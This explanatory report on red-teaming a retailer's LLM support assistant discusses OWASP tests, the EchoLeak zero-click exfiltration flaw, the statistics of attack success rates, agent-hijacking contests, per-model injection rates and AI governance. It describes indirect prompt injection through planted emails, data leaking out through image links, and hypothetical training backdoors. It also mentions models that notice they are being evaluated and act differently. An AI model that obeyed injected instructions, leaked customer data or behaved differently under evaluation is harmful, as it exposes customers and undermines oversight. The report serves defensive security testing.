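| Hidden context exposure | Try to extract the instructions, then check what an attacker could do with the full text | Keep keys and secret codes out of the context | A dated copy of the context and the reviewer's notes | Partly |
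| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Try to rebuild complaints from a copy of the search index | Enforce permissions during the search and protect backups | Recovered text and access records | **Hardly** |
| Improper output handling | See whether an employee's browser fetches an image linked in a draft reply | Show drafts as plain text and block outside images | The browser's network log | Partly |

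Several of these tests bypass the model. OWASP's *AI Exchange* recommends sending invented tool calls directly to the software that controls access. If a team tests the refund limit only through the assistant and the model declines to request the refund, the team does not learn whether the payment code would have stopped it. Sending the request directly to the payment code would reveal a limit that exists only in the system prompt.

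The document search needs the same treatment. If it retrieves another customer's complaint, it has failed, even if the assistant doesn't quote it. The private text is already in the assistant's context, and a differently worded question might lead the assistant to reveal it.

When testers plant instructions in a document, they should confirm that the search can find the document before checking whether the model follows the instructions. Suppose 50 runs produce no improper refunds because the search never retrieved the planted page. A reader would probably take "0 successes in 50 attempts" as evidence about the model, even though the model never saw the instructions. OWASP recommends adding the document through the retailer's real intake process, which also tests any filters in that process. It also recommends planting text in documents that rank low in the search, because later sorting can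 move them up.

Before the attacks begin, an engineer should test the permission checks in the table with ordinary requests, confirming that a refund below the limit goes through and one above it is refused. Otherwise, the team can't tell a control that failed under attack from one that never worked. Longer conversations need their own tests, since an assistant that resists a single hostile message may comply by the tenth.

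A test's result can also depend on when the tester runs it. If the retailer deletes a complaint from its shared drive, the search index or a cache may still contain a copy. A tester should search for the complaint after the deletion and keep the result, because a record of the deletion does not show whether the copies are gone.

OWASP advises agreeing in advance how deeply to test each part of the system, and reporting any untested part as a finding. Otherwise, a table with ten rows can easily look like complete coverage. If the team had no access to the index, it should report that nobody tested it. An empty row under "vulnerabilities found" would suggest to the directors that the team had tested the index and found no problems.

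### Risks beyond an outside tester's reach

A tester who can only send messages to the assistant has almost no chance of finding a well-hidden backdoor in the model. Suppose a supplier's training data taught the model to approve any refund when a message contained a particular sequence of three words. An attacker who knew the sequence could trigger the backdoor with one message. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion possible sequences, so a team that tried a million different ones would cover only a millionth of them.

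Better methods might improve those odds, especially with access to the model's internals, but the retailer rents its model and doesn't have that access. It can still keep a set of reference questions and ask them again after each update. OWASP lists this kind of performance validation as a way to detect poisoning. It would detect a model that had started quoting the wrong refund deadline to everyone, but not one with a hidden trigger.

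The documents that the assistant searches are easier to test than the training data, if the tester gets realistic access. OWASP suggests changing the documents the way an attacker could, for example through a shared drive. The retailer could give a tester a temporary employee's account and see whether the tester can use it to alter the returns policy on the test copy. This tests the retailer's controls over its documents but doesn't show how its supplier chose the training data.

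A compromised supplier is similarly hard to test for. The free email connector might pass every functional test while secretly copying messages to its author. An internal engineer can inspect the connector's code and watch its network connections, whereas an outsider sees only that the emails arrive. The harmful version may also arrive in an update after the test has finished.

For these risks, the retailer has to ask for records. The AISVS has chapters on training data, the supply chain and changes to models, and OWASP recommends citing its requirements when evaluating suppliers. The AISVS wiki describes the audit steps and evidence for each requirement. The retailer could ask its model supplier who can change the training data and how the supplier detects unauthorised changes. The retailer could also use OWASP's generator for AI bills of materials, which are inventories of the components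 in an AI system.

A supplier's records are weaker evidence than a successful direct test, because the supplier can be mistaken or dishonest. But they are better evidence than a few hundred harmless replies from the model, which a backdoored model would probably produce too.

### Which defence stopped the attack

When attacks stop working after a repair, it may be unclear which defence stopped them. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat* (Maiorano, June 2026) tried to find out by running the same attacks against targets with different defences. The approach is good, but the results show how easily a test can credit the wrong defence.

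Maiorano built four small programs that imitated an LLM application. One had no defences, and another had only a filter that refused messages matching any of eight patterns. A third had only budget controls, which capped the length of replies, permitted a single model and limited requests to five per second. The fourth had both the filter and the budget controls, and it also required a login for the list of tools and removed credentials and personal data from text.

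A scanner attacked each program with 17 probes covering five categories from the 2025 edition of the OWASP list. It ran the full test ten times per program. One probe could produce several findings because the scanner tried it at different addresses and in different combinations.

| Risk in the 2025 edition | Probes | No defences | Phrase filter only | Budget controls only | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
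| Prompt injection | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total findings | 17 | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The budget controls reduced the findings from 40 to 6, while the phrase filter left 25. This does not by itself show that the budget controls are the best single defence, because a limit on requests cannot detect a prompt injection and none of the budget controls hides a password.

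The scanner sent its probes in quick succession from one address. Once it passed five requests in a second, the program rejected everything else, including probes that would have succeeded. These rejections produced the zeros for prompt injection, disclosure and system prompt leakage in the budget column. Maiorano had predicted findings in all three categories and recorded the zeros as misses. Maiorano warns that a company that later raises its rate limit for heavy users could bring back a disclosure problem without noticing.

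In a separate test, Maiorano sent 60 attack templates and 300 paraphrases to the targets. At full speed, the two targets with a rate limit appeared to block at least 98 per cent, but only because the requests arrived so quickly. When Maiorano slowed the requests down, the budget-only target blocked none. The fully defended target blocked 10 per cent of the templates and 2 per cent of the paraphrases, the same as the target with only the phrase filter.

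The retailer could make the same mistake. If its mail server accepts 20 messages an hour from each sender, and a tester sends 200 planted emails in an hour from one account, at least 180 never reach the assistant. The report would show a success rate of no more than 10 per cent even if every delivered email worked. An attacker with ten accounts would get much better results. The team should therefore count the attacks sent and the attacks that reached the model separately.

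The phrase filter blocked few attacks in the same test. In the original wording, it blocked 4 of 20 prompt injections (20 per cent) and 2 of 8 attempts to extract the system prompt (25 per cent). It blocked 5 of 100 paraphrased injections (5 per cent) and none of the 40 paraphrased extraction attempts, which gives the falls of 15 and 25 percentage points that the paper reports. The filter had removed every prompt-injection finding in the 17-probe test, but in this larger set it missed four fifths of the injections even in their original wording.

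The fall under paraphrasing is less surprising given that the filter looked for trigger words and Maiorano asked a Gemini model to rewrite each attack without its original ones. The sample was also small, and Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 paraphrases by hand to see whether they preserved the attack's intent. The experiment is good evidence that simple phrase matching is a poor defence, but it doesn't reliably show how much paraphrasing would weaken a modern filter that considers a message's meaning.

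Maiorano also put Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the full set of defences and got the same block rates again. The paper cautiously concludes that the model's own safety training added nothing measurable on this set of attacks. Even that may be too strong, because the test counted a refusal only when the reply contained the filter's standard wording, and could easily have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently.

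The targets were simple stand-ins that mostly echoed what they received. They gave the same counts in all ten runs, which shows that the programs were consistent but adds little evidence about a real application. The probes were also narrower than their category names suggest. "Excessive agency" meant that a stranger could view the list of tools, which is very different from getting the retailer's assistant to issue an improper refund. The prompt-injection probes were all direct messages, with none sent through a planted email.

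The method is still worth copying on a better target. The retailer could attack its test copy with all defences off, then with only the mail filter on, then with only the order-service restriction on, and finally with both. If the address leaks disappeared only in the runs with the restriction, the retailer would know not to rely on the filter. Three defences give eight combinations, so testers of a large system would need to select which ones to run. They should also design attacks to get around each defence, since a fixed set of attacks may be easier for one defence to stop than another.

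In *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) covered all ten categories of the 2025 edition, but their results are even less informative about a deployed application. They wrote 100 hostile prompts, ten for each category, and asked ten of Meta's Llama models whether each prompt was safe. Five were general models and five were Llama Guard models, which Meta trained to classify content.

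Llama-Guard-3-1B recognised 76 per cent of the prompts as unsafe. Two base models, which had no training in following instructions, scored zero. Shahin and Alsmadi searched each reply for the word "unsafe" and counted anything else as "safe", so a base model that rambled without answering the question would also score zero. They report no harmless prompts in the test, so a program that called every message unsafe would have scored 100 per cent, even though it would have made the retailer's assistant useless.

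One small general model, for example, recognised all ten prompts in the supply-chain category, but recognising a message about an unverified component doesn't check the components in an application. The retailer could use a benchmark like this to compare message filters if it added plenty of ordinary customer emails, but not to claim that it had tested for supply-chain risk.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for its office software. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes it as proof of "zero-click data exfiltration", meaning that an attacker could take data without the victim clicking on anything. OWASP gives it as an example of agent goal hijack, in which hidden prompts made assistants send data out silently.

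An attack like this is possible when an assistant has all three abilities in Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta". In the terms of the 2026 LLM list, the attack starts with indirect prompt injection and the harm is sensitive information disclosure. Sending the data out can involve excessive agency if the assistant is free to send messages itself. It involves improper output handling if other software acts on the assistant's text, as with the image link in the retailer's draft replies. A company that assigned each risk to a different team might have nobody responsible for the attack as a whole.

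A filter on incoming text could have stopped only some versions of such an attack. Stricter file permissions could have limited the loss but probably wouldn't have prevented it, because an office assistant needs access to its user's files and the user is entitled to read them.

Keeping outside messages and private files in separate runs would be a much stronger defence. The retailer does this when it turns off order lookup for strangers' mail. This restriction would limit an office assistant more, since people want it to answer a client's email using the company's own documents.

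The remaining layer to defend is the point where data leaves the system, which is arguably the best place to contain this kind of attack. Software outside the model could block automatic connections to outside addresses or require the user's approval before data leaves the company. This check would have to cover links and images as well as messages, and a list of approved addresses would help only if none of those sites could pass the data on.

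A hook on tool calls might miss data that leaves through an image link, because a browser that fetches an image is not making a tool call. The retailer's red team can test for this by putting an invented address in the order database, sending a planted email and watching all outgoing network traffic, since the replies alone might not show the address leaving.

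## What red-team results can and cannot show

Suppose the retailer repairs its order service, and the red team then sends 300 planted emails to the test copy without getting it to disclose a single address. The directors can't conclude from this alone that the assistant is secure, because what the result shows depends on which emails the team sent, how many times it tried each one, and how it would have recognised a success.

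### What the attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that a judge counted as successes. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another model. If the judge J gives each response R a 1 for success or a 0 for failure, the rate over n attempts is

rate = [J(R₁) + J(R₂) + … + J(Rₙ)] / n

This formula counts every attempt separately, but testers often make several attempts at one goal and count the goal as achieved if any of them works. Suppose the red team tries to obtain ten customers' addresses and sends 20 emails for each. If eight of the 200 emails succeed and together reveal four of the addresses, the success rate is 4 per cent by attempt and 40 per cent by goal. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a January 2026 paper by researchers at Microsoft, published rates generally count goals rather than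 attacks, despite the name, and studies often leave the definition unclear.

The choice of attack set or judge can change the result just as much, for example when testers use stock jailbreaks or a judge that reads only the replies. A report that gives an attack success rate without the attack set, the number of attempts per goal and the judge leaves out most of what readers need to interpret it.

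### Repeated attempts, clean results and faulty judges

A planted email that succeeds 2 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. An attacker can easily send 50 emails, so a director who reads "2 per cent" may underestimate the risk.

Real attempts are rarely independent. In 2025 Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, measured how often strong prompt injections succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7 per cent for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 38 per cent of the time in ten tries and 99 per cent in 100. The measured figures were 33.6 and 63 per cent. Some targets were presumably much harder than others, so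 extra attempts at the hard ones kept failing.

The same thing could happen at the retailer. If a planted email never works on half of the assistant's tasks and works 4 per cent of the time on the other half, the average success rate is still 2 per cent. Fifty attempts at a randomly chosen task would then have only about a 43 per cent chance of at least one success. But an attacker wouldn't keep choosing at random, and 50 attempts at a weak task would have about an 87 per cent chance. A success rate for each task is therefore more useful to the retailer than one average.

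A clean result needs a different calculation. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in 300 independent attempts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, so the team can put a 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of roughly 1 per cent. (A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.)

If the true success rate equals that bound, an attacker who also sends 300 emails has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. A test with no successes therefore can't rule out a successful attack by someone who tries as often as the testers did.

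The bound also applies only to the kinds of attack the team sampled. If all 300 emails were plain English text, the result provides no bound for instructions hidden in a photograph. If the team wrote 30 emails and sent each one ten times, the 300 attempts may be little more informative than 30 separate ones, which would put the bound nearer 10 per cent.

Errors by the judge can distort a rate even when the sample is large. Suppose 5 per cent of attacks really succeed, and the judge catches 90 per cent of the successes but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the failures. The measured rate will on average be

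0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0925

or 9.25 per cent, nearly twice the true rate. More than half of the flagged attacks are false alarms, because there are so many more failures than successes for the judge to get wrong.

If a repair cuts the true rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the rate measured with the same judge would fall from 9.25 per cent to 5.85 per cent. The repair would have stopped four out of five successful attacks, but the measured fall would be only a little over a third, and the retailer might abandon a good repair. If the team has measured the judge's error rates by reviewing a sample by hand, it can correct for them by subtracting the false-positive rate from the measured rate and dividing the result by the difference between the share of successes caught and the false-positive rate. In this example, the correction turns 9.25 per cent back into 5 per cent.

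For refunds, the retailer can avoid most of this trouble by using the payment log as the judge.

### When two rates are comparable

The retailer will often want to compare rates, perhaps before and after a repair or between two suppliers' models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* sets two conditions for such comparisons. Conceptual coherence means that the two rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures the quantity it is meant to estimate.

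The paper explains the first condition with a medical example. If researchers compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, nobody would accept the result as evidence for the new drug, however many patients took part. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't help when the two numbers measure different things.

A published comparison of two jailbreak methods had this problem. One method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, adds a computer-generated string of characters to a harmful request. The other, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The original study reported success rates of 31 per cent for the first method and 89 per cent for the second on Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model.

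But the first method got one response per request, while the second got 392 (eight from each of 49 settings), and the study scored only the most promising one. If each response has just a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is about 98 per cent. The large difference in the rates might therefore come mostly from the number of attempts.

The Microsoft researchers tested this by repeating the experiment with 100 harmful requests and two Llama 2 models. They collected 49 responses to each request at each setting. When they counted a single response per request, the success rate stayed near 20 per cent at all but the most random settings. When they counted a request as successful if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the rate rose as the settings became more random.

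More randomness made many of the requests less likely to succeed on a given try. But it also gave a small chance of success to others that had practically none, and a small chance becomes a large one over 49 tries. So the settings mattered mainly in combination with repeated tries.

In another experiment, the researchers took 160 requests from a study that had compared 17 jailbreak methods. They sent each request to Llama 2 7B 50 times without a jailbreak, using a very random sampling setting, and got at least one success for 83 per cent of them. The best method in the original study had scored 88 per cent on the same model, and most of the others had scored below 60 per cent. The two studies used different judges, so these figures aren't exactly comparable either. The 83 per cent may also be too high, because very random settings can produce nonsense that some judges mistake for compliance.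 Still, vendors who cite a sophisticated attack tool's success rate should first show that the tool does better than sending the plain request 50 times.

Measurement can also fail because the requests aren't harmful. The same set of 160 included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers found that answering only one of its ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Another seven were borderline, and two were plainly acceptable. A model that answered all ten would look very unsafe on this measure, even though most of its answers wouldn't clearly break the policy.

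Using the same judge for two systems isn't enough to make their measured attack success rates comparable. The paper gives an example in which half of all attacks succeed against each system, and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both. It misses more successes on the first and raises more false alarms on the second, so the measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent, and a buyer would choose the first system even though both are equally vulnerable.

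The models in these experiments date from 2023, but the argument is mostly arithmetic and applies equally to new ones. Its requirements are strict, and few red-team reports could fully meet them. The retailer can get close when it tests a repair by sending equal numbers of emails to the old and new versions and judging both from the payment log. It should write new emails using the same methods as before, because engineers may have tailored the repair to the old ones.

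The paper exempts red teaming that only aims to show a failure exists. If the team obtains one address with one planted email, it has proved the leak is possible, and nobody needs a success rate to start fixing it.

### The 2025 agent contest

A contest that Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, then the largest public test of agents, shows how these choices affect real results. People from around the world attacked agents built on 22 leading models. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored the contest together with AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers from Gray Swan, the institute and elsewhere, describes the design and results.

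The organisers wrote 44 scenarios and released them in four weekly waves. Each had an agent, simulated tools, a goal for the attacker and criteria for success. The goals were to make an agent leak private information, adopt an objective that overrode its guidelines, produce prohibited content, or take a forbidden action with its tools. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. They could type to the agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read. Prizes totalling $171,800 rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed and being first to break a model. An automated judge gave the initial verdicts, and participants could appeal to human experts.

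Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4 per cent) succeeded. The paper reports a higher overall rate, 12.7 per cent, because it divides successes by user sessions, each of which could contain many attempts.

| Attacker's goal | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leak private information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopt a conflicting objective | 7.0% | Not reported |
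| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Take a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The row for forbidden actions, which would include an improper refund, matters most to the retailer. In that row, indirect attacks succeeded nearly nine times as often as direct ones. A red team that used only the chat window would have tested only direct attacks.

Every model repeatedly failed on every type of behaviour the contest targeted. The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that hadn't taken part. A single attempt broke the rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model, and for most models ten attempts broke them in nearly all scenarios. These rates come from the best attacks in a month-long contest, so they show what a well-equipped attacker could have done in 2025 and would greatly overstate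 the success of an ordinary attacker.

The contest's attack success rates are hard to use as precise measurements. One model, OpenAI's o3, was added late, after participants had had weeks of practice, which may have inflated its rate, according to the paper. Participants also had a reason to appeal when the automated judge rejected an attack, but no reason to report an attack it had accepted by mistake. The contest is best understood as very strong evidence that all of these agents could be broken, and weaker evidence about their exact ranking.

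Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's tests, gives figures for a newer contest, held from 16 to 27 November 2026. Participants succeeded in 2.8 per cent of 5.7 million attempts, and the rates for individual models ranged from 0.3 to 11.4 per cent. The difference between this overall rate and the earlier contest's 3.4 per cent is not a reliable measure of how much safer agents became, because the contests had different models and participants, and people choose harder targets when the easy ones no longer earn prizes.

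### Injection rates for current models

Model developers now report prompt-injection tests in system cards, the safety and testing documents they release with their models. Gray Swan also publishes its own results. The table gives some of the most recent figures. They all come from tests of models and their suppliers' safeguards, not of a particular shop's assistant.

| Model | Tester and date | Conditions | Attack success rate |
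|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan, late 2026 | Indirect, within 15 attacks | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan, late 2026 | Indirect, within 15 attacks | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan, late 2026 | Indirect, within 15 attacks | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan, late 2026 | Indirect, within 15 attacks | 94.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, October 2026 | Direct | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, October 2026 | Indirect | 2.87% |
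| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, July 2026 | Indirect, one attack | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, July 2026 | Indirect, within 15 attacks | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Browser, no added safeguards | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Browser, added safeguards, 129 scenarios | 0% |

Gray Swan's late-2026 rates are the probability that at least one of 15 different attacks compromises the model, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Claude models came close behind the two Gemini models. The figure for Kimi comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The rates differ greatly, and because these models faced the same kind of test, the differences are probably a fair reason to prefer one supplier over another. Open-weight models, which a company can download and run itself,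 generally did worse than closed ones.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests the model was 99.99 per cent robust to direct attacks and 97.13 per cent robust to indirect ones. The failure rate for indirect attacks, 2.87 per cent, is close to Gemini's 2.3 per cent, but these figures can't be used to rank the two models. If OpenAI's figure is for single attacks, at least one of 15 independent attacks would succeed about 35 per cent of the time. OpenAI also chose its own attacks, which could be harder or easier than Gray Swan's.

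Test results for an earlier OpenAI model varied widely with how the attacks reached it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a low failure rate for attacks made directly through chat and a higher one for attacks that came through tools and outside content. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that 20.0 per cent of attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts in Gray Swan's indirect test, which used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. A buyer who saw only the direct-attack result would have had little warning of this.

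The Decoder covered Claude Opus 5's browser result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic published the model's *System Card* (2026) on 24 July. The zero figure applies only with Auto Mode, in which one layer of software scans incoming material for hidden instructions and another blocks dangerous actions. Auto Mode is part of Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Cowork. A retailer that builds its own assistant on the model may not get the same protection, so the 3.7 per cent figure may be more relevant to it.

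No successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, by the same calculation as for the 300 emails. The result is impressive, but it falls well short of showing that the problem is solved.

There has been progress, however. In the same July comparison, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. These two figures are much more comparable with each other than with the 2025 figures for Opus 4.5, which may come from a different set of attacks. The 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 and the 2.3 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon may also come from different tests, because Gray Swan's tracker had moved to version 2.0 of its indirect-injection benchmark by December 2026.

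### From "found nothing" to "secure"

A red team that finds nothing serious in the retailer's assistant shows that the assistant is secure only if the testers matched future attackers in skill, time, access and range of attacks, and the system stays as it was during the test. Each of these assumptions is often false.

Testers vary greatly in skill. Gray Swan counted 4,508 participants in the November 2026 contest, and only 1,179 of them (26 per cent) broke any of the models. Those 1,179 broke them 157,308 times in total. Many of the rest may have given up after a few attempts, so the 26 per cent figure isn't a clean measure of ability. Still, a retailer that had hired one participant at random would most likely have received a report with no findings, although the models were vulnerable.

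More time usually means more attempts, and sometimes better ones. VentureBeat cites figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, but the success rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. A tester who stopped after one attempt would usually have seen the attack fail. The retailer's red team may have a week, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the assistant is running.

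Access determines which parts of the system a test covers. The same Opus 4.6 model, without any safeguards, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. A team with access only to that environment could have truthfully reported a perfect score for a model that was easy to hijack elsewhere. At the retailer, a team with a customer account but no permission to send email could similarly miss weaknesses that attackers could exploit by email.

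The variety of attacks is harder to check, because many attempts can look like wide coverage. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm compared two automated attack tools on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers retrained the target model on each collection, then attacked each resulting model in ways not covered by its training. In the worst case, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the model trained on the larger collection, and on 11 against the model trained on the smaller one.

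The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups, although forty tasks is a small sample and the researchers had chosen ones with known weaknesses. They attribute the result to tools finding one trick that works and rewording it for new tasks. The tools' checks for variety measure differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters. A retailer that reads "7,132 successful attacks" in a report should ask how many different techniques they used. It should ask the same about thousands of failed attacks, since they might all be versions of one ineffective technique.

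Real attackers also adapt to the defences they meet. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tailored their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them over 90 per cent of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. Paraphrasing alone weakened the phrase filter in Maiorano's experiment. Standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average against the improved defence developed in the comparison of attack tools, but attackers that kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries broke up to 10 per cent of the 40 weak tasks.

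Finally, red-team results hold only while the system stays the same, and a newer model isn't always safer. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as having seen "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in those two models, which led the company to adjust what they refuse. Attacks change too. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter warned that attackers have begun using long, code-like passages that models mistake for real instructions, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

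Even an unchanged model may behave differently in a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being evaluated in their outputs more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also acknowledges that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

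These concerns are mainly about models' own decisions, and it is less clear how much they affect prompt injection. The retailer can reduce the problem with little effort by making its test copy realistic. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how the Chrome team did this for a browsing agent. An obviously artificial web address could reveal to the agent that a site was fake, so the team let it visit ordinary addresses and secretly redirected it to simulated sites. An order from "Test Customer 7" might likewise reveal the retailer's test, so the invented customers should have believable names and orders.

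### A claim the retailer can defend

Someone could conclude from all this that a clean red-team result is worthless. That would be wrong, because a test can support a claim that is limited to what the team actually did. After the repair to the order service, the retailer's report might say:

> From 23 to 27 November 2026, three testers attacked a copy of the support assistant that had the same model version, system prompt, tools and permissions as the live assistant on 20 November. They wrote 3,000 emails using ten kinds of indirect injection, picked 300 at random and sent each one once. We confirmed from the logs that all 300 reached the model. According to the payment log and a search of all outgoing traffic, none caused a payment or disclosed customer data. We are 95 per cent confident that the average success rate of the 3,000 emails, under these conditions, is below about 1 per cent.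 We did not test attachments, delivery notes or the customer chat. This result no longer applies if the model, prompt, tools or permissions change.

Because the team chose the 300 emails at random from the 3,000 it wrote, it can extend its result to all 3,000. No statistical method can extend the result to an eleventh kind of injection, so the quality of the claim depends heavily on whether the ten kinds were well chosen. A reader can judge that only if the report describes them.

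The team should also report how many ordinary emails the assistant handled correctly during the test, because the attack success rate alone can make a defence look better than it is. In the comparison of attack tools, the researchers also tried PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document it considers suspicious. Help Net Security reports that under one attack it blocked slightly more injections than the researchers' own defence, but the agent behind it completed the user's real task only 16 per cent of the time.

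A direct test of the order service can support a stronger claim, because rewording an email can't get around a rule in the service's code. The claim covers only that route to the data, and the code could still contain a mistake, but the retailer should rely on the direct test more than on the 300 emails.

Directors may not want to read a paragraph of conditions, and by the time the result reaches them, it may well have been shortened to "300 attacks, none successful". That makes it easy to draw the conclusion the testers were careful to avoid in their report. The testers can make this less likely by stating what they didn't test in the same sentence as the result.

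The directors also need to know what a 1 per cent success rate would mean in practice before anyone with the authority to accept the remaining risk decides whether it is low enough. That depends largely on how many attempts an attacker gets. At 1 per cent, an attacker who made 300 independent attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 5 per cent for five attempts. If the retailer's monitoring detected a planted email by the fifth attempt and staff then switched off the mail intake, the assistant would be far harder to exploit. The red team can also test detection by continuing to send emails until somebody notices.

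## What a governance programme contains and what the law requires

After the repair to the order service, the red team can tell the retailer's directors that probably fewer than 1 per cent of its planted emails would work. The retailer needs a governance programme to decide whether that is good enough, and who should switch the assistant off if it isn't, because the testers can't make those decisions. A governance programme consists of the standing roles, rules, records and decisions by which an organisation directs its use of AI and answers for it.

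### The parts of a programme

Frameworks divide the work differently, but a full programme has roughly eleven working parts.

| Part | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Inventory | Which AI systems the organisation uses, including any that staff adopted without asking |
| Named owner | Which person answers for each system |
| Risk classification | How much scrutiny each system gets |
| Power to approve or stop | Who can let a system go live, and who can switch it off |
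| Acceptance of residual risk | Who may decide to live with the risk that remains after defences are in place |
| Supplier and data rules | What suppliers must promise, and which data a system may use |
| Impact assessment | Who could come to harm, including people who never use the system |
| Monitoring | What staff watch once the system is live, and what makes them act |
| Incident response | Who does what when something goes wrong, and whom they must tell |
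| Independent audit | Whether the other parts work as the organisation claims |
| Retirement | When to shut a system down, and what happens to its data and accounts |

OWASP advises organisations to begin with the inventory and then classify each system by its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and its potential impact. At the retailer, the support assistant would rank high on all three, while a tool that drafts product descriptions would rank low. While compiling the inventory, the retailer might also find a program that the personnel department bought to sort job applicants' CVs. This program has little autonomy but could prevent someone from getting a job.

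The owner of a system shouldn't always be the person who accepts its risks. The head of customer service wants the support assistant because it saves money, which is a reason to accept too much risk. The retailer could let the owner accept small refund losses but require a director to decide whether to accept any risk to customers' personal data.

Stopping a system should also require less authority than starting it. In the sample finding, the immediate step was to turn off order lookup for incoming mail that day. The engineer on the night shift should be able to do this without a director's approval, though turning order lookup back on can require it. If the engineer has to find a director first, the assistant may go on leaking addresses until morning.

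A programme can have all eleven parts on paper without affecting anything. A reasonable first check is whether it has ever delayed or refused a launch.

### NIST's framework

NIST, the US standards institute, published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023 for voluntary use. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies, roles and tolerance for risk. Under Map, it describes what a system is for and whom it could affect. Under Measure, it tests for risks and tracks them, and under Manage, it decides what to do about them.

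In NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the Govern function applies at every stage, while an organisation can apply the other three functions to particular systems at particular times. The retailer would write one rule about who may accept risk, but it would map, measure and manage the support assistant and the CV program separately.

Each function breaks down into categories and subcategories. NIST warns that the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and need not follow a fixed order. This makes the framework easy to adapt, but it also lets two companies follow it while doing very different things.

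Adversarial testing belongs mainly under Measure 2.7, the subcategory for evaluating security and resilience. The results then go to Manage, where Manage 1.1 covers deciding whether to proceed with the system and Manage 1.4 covers documenting residual risk. The red-team report informs the decision to proceed, which someone outside the red team has to make.

NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. The NIST working group that informed it focused on governance, content provenance (where a piece of content came from), pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. Red teaming comes under pre-deployment testing. The profile's actions under Measure 2.7 include red teaming for prompt injection, data poisoning and the copying of models.

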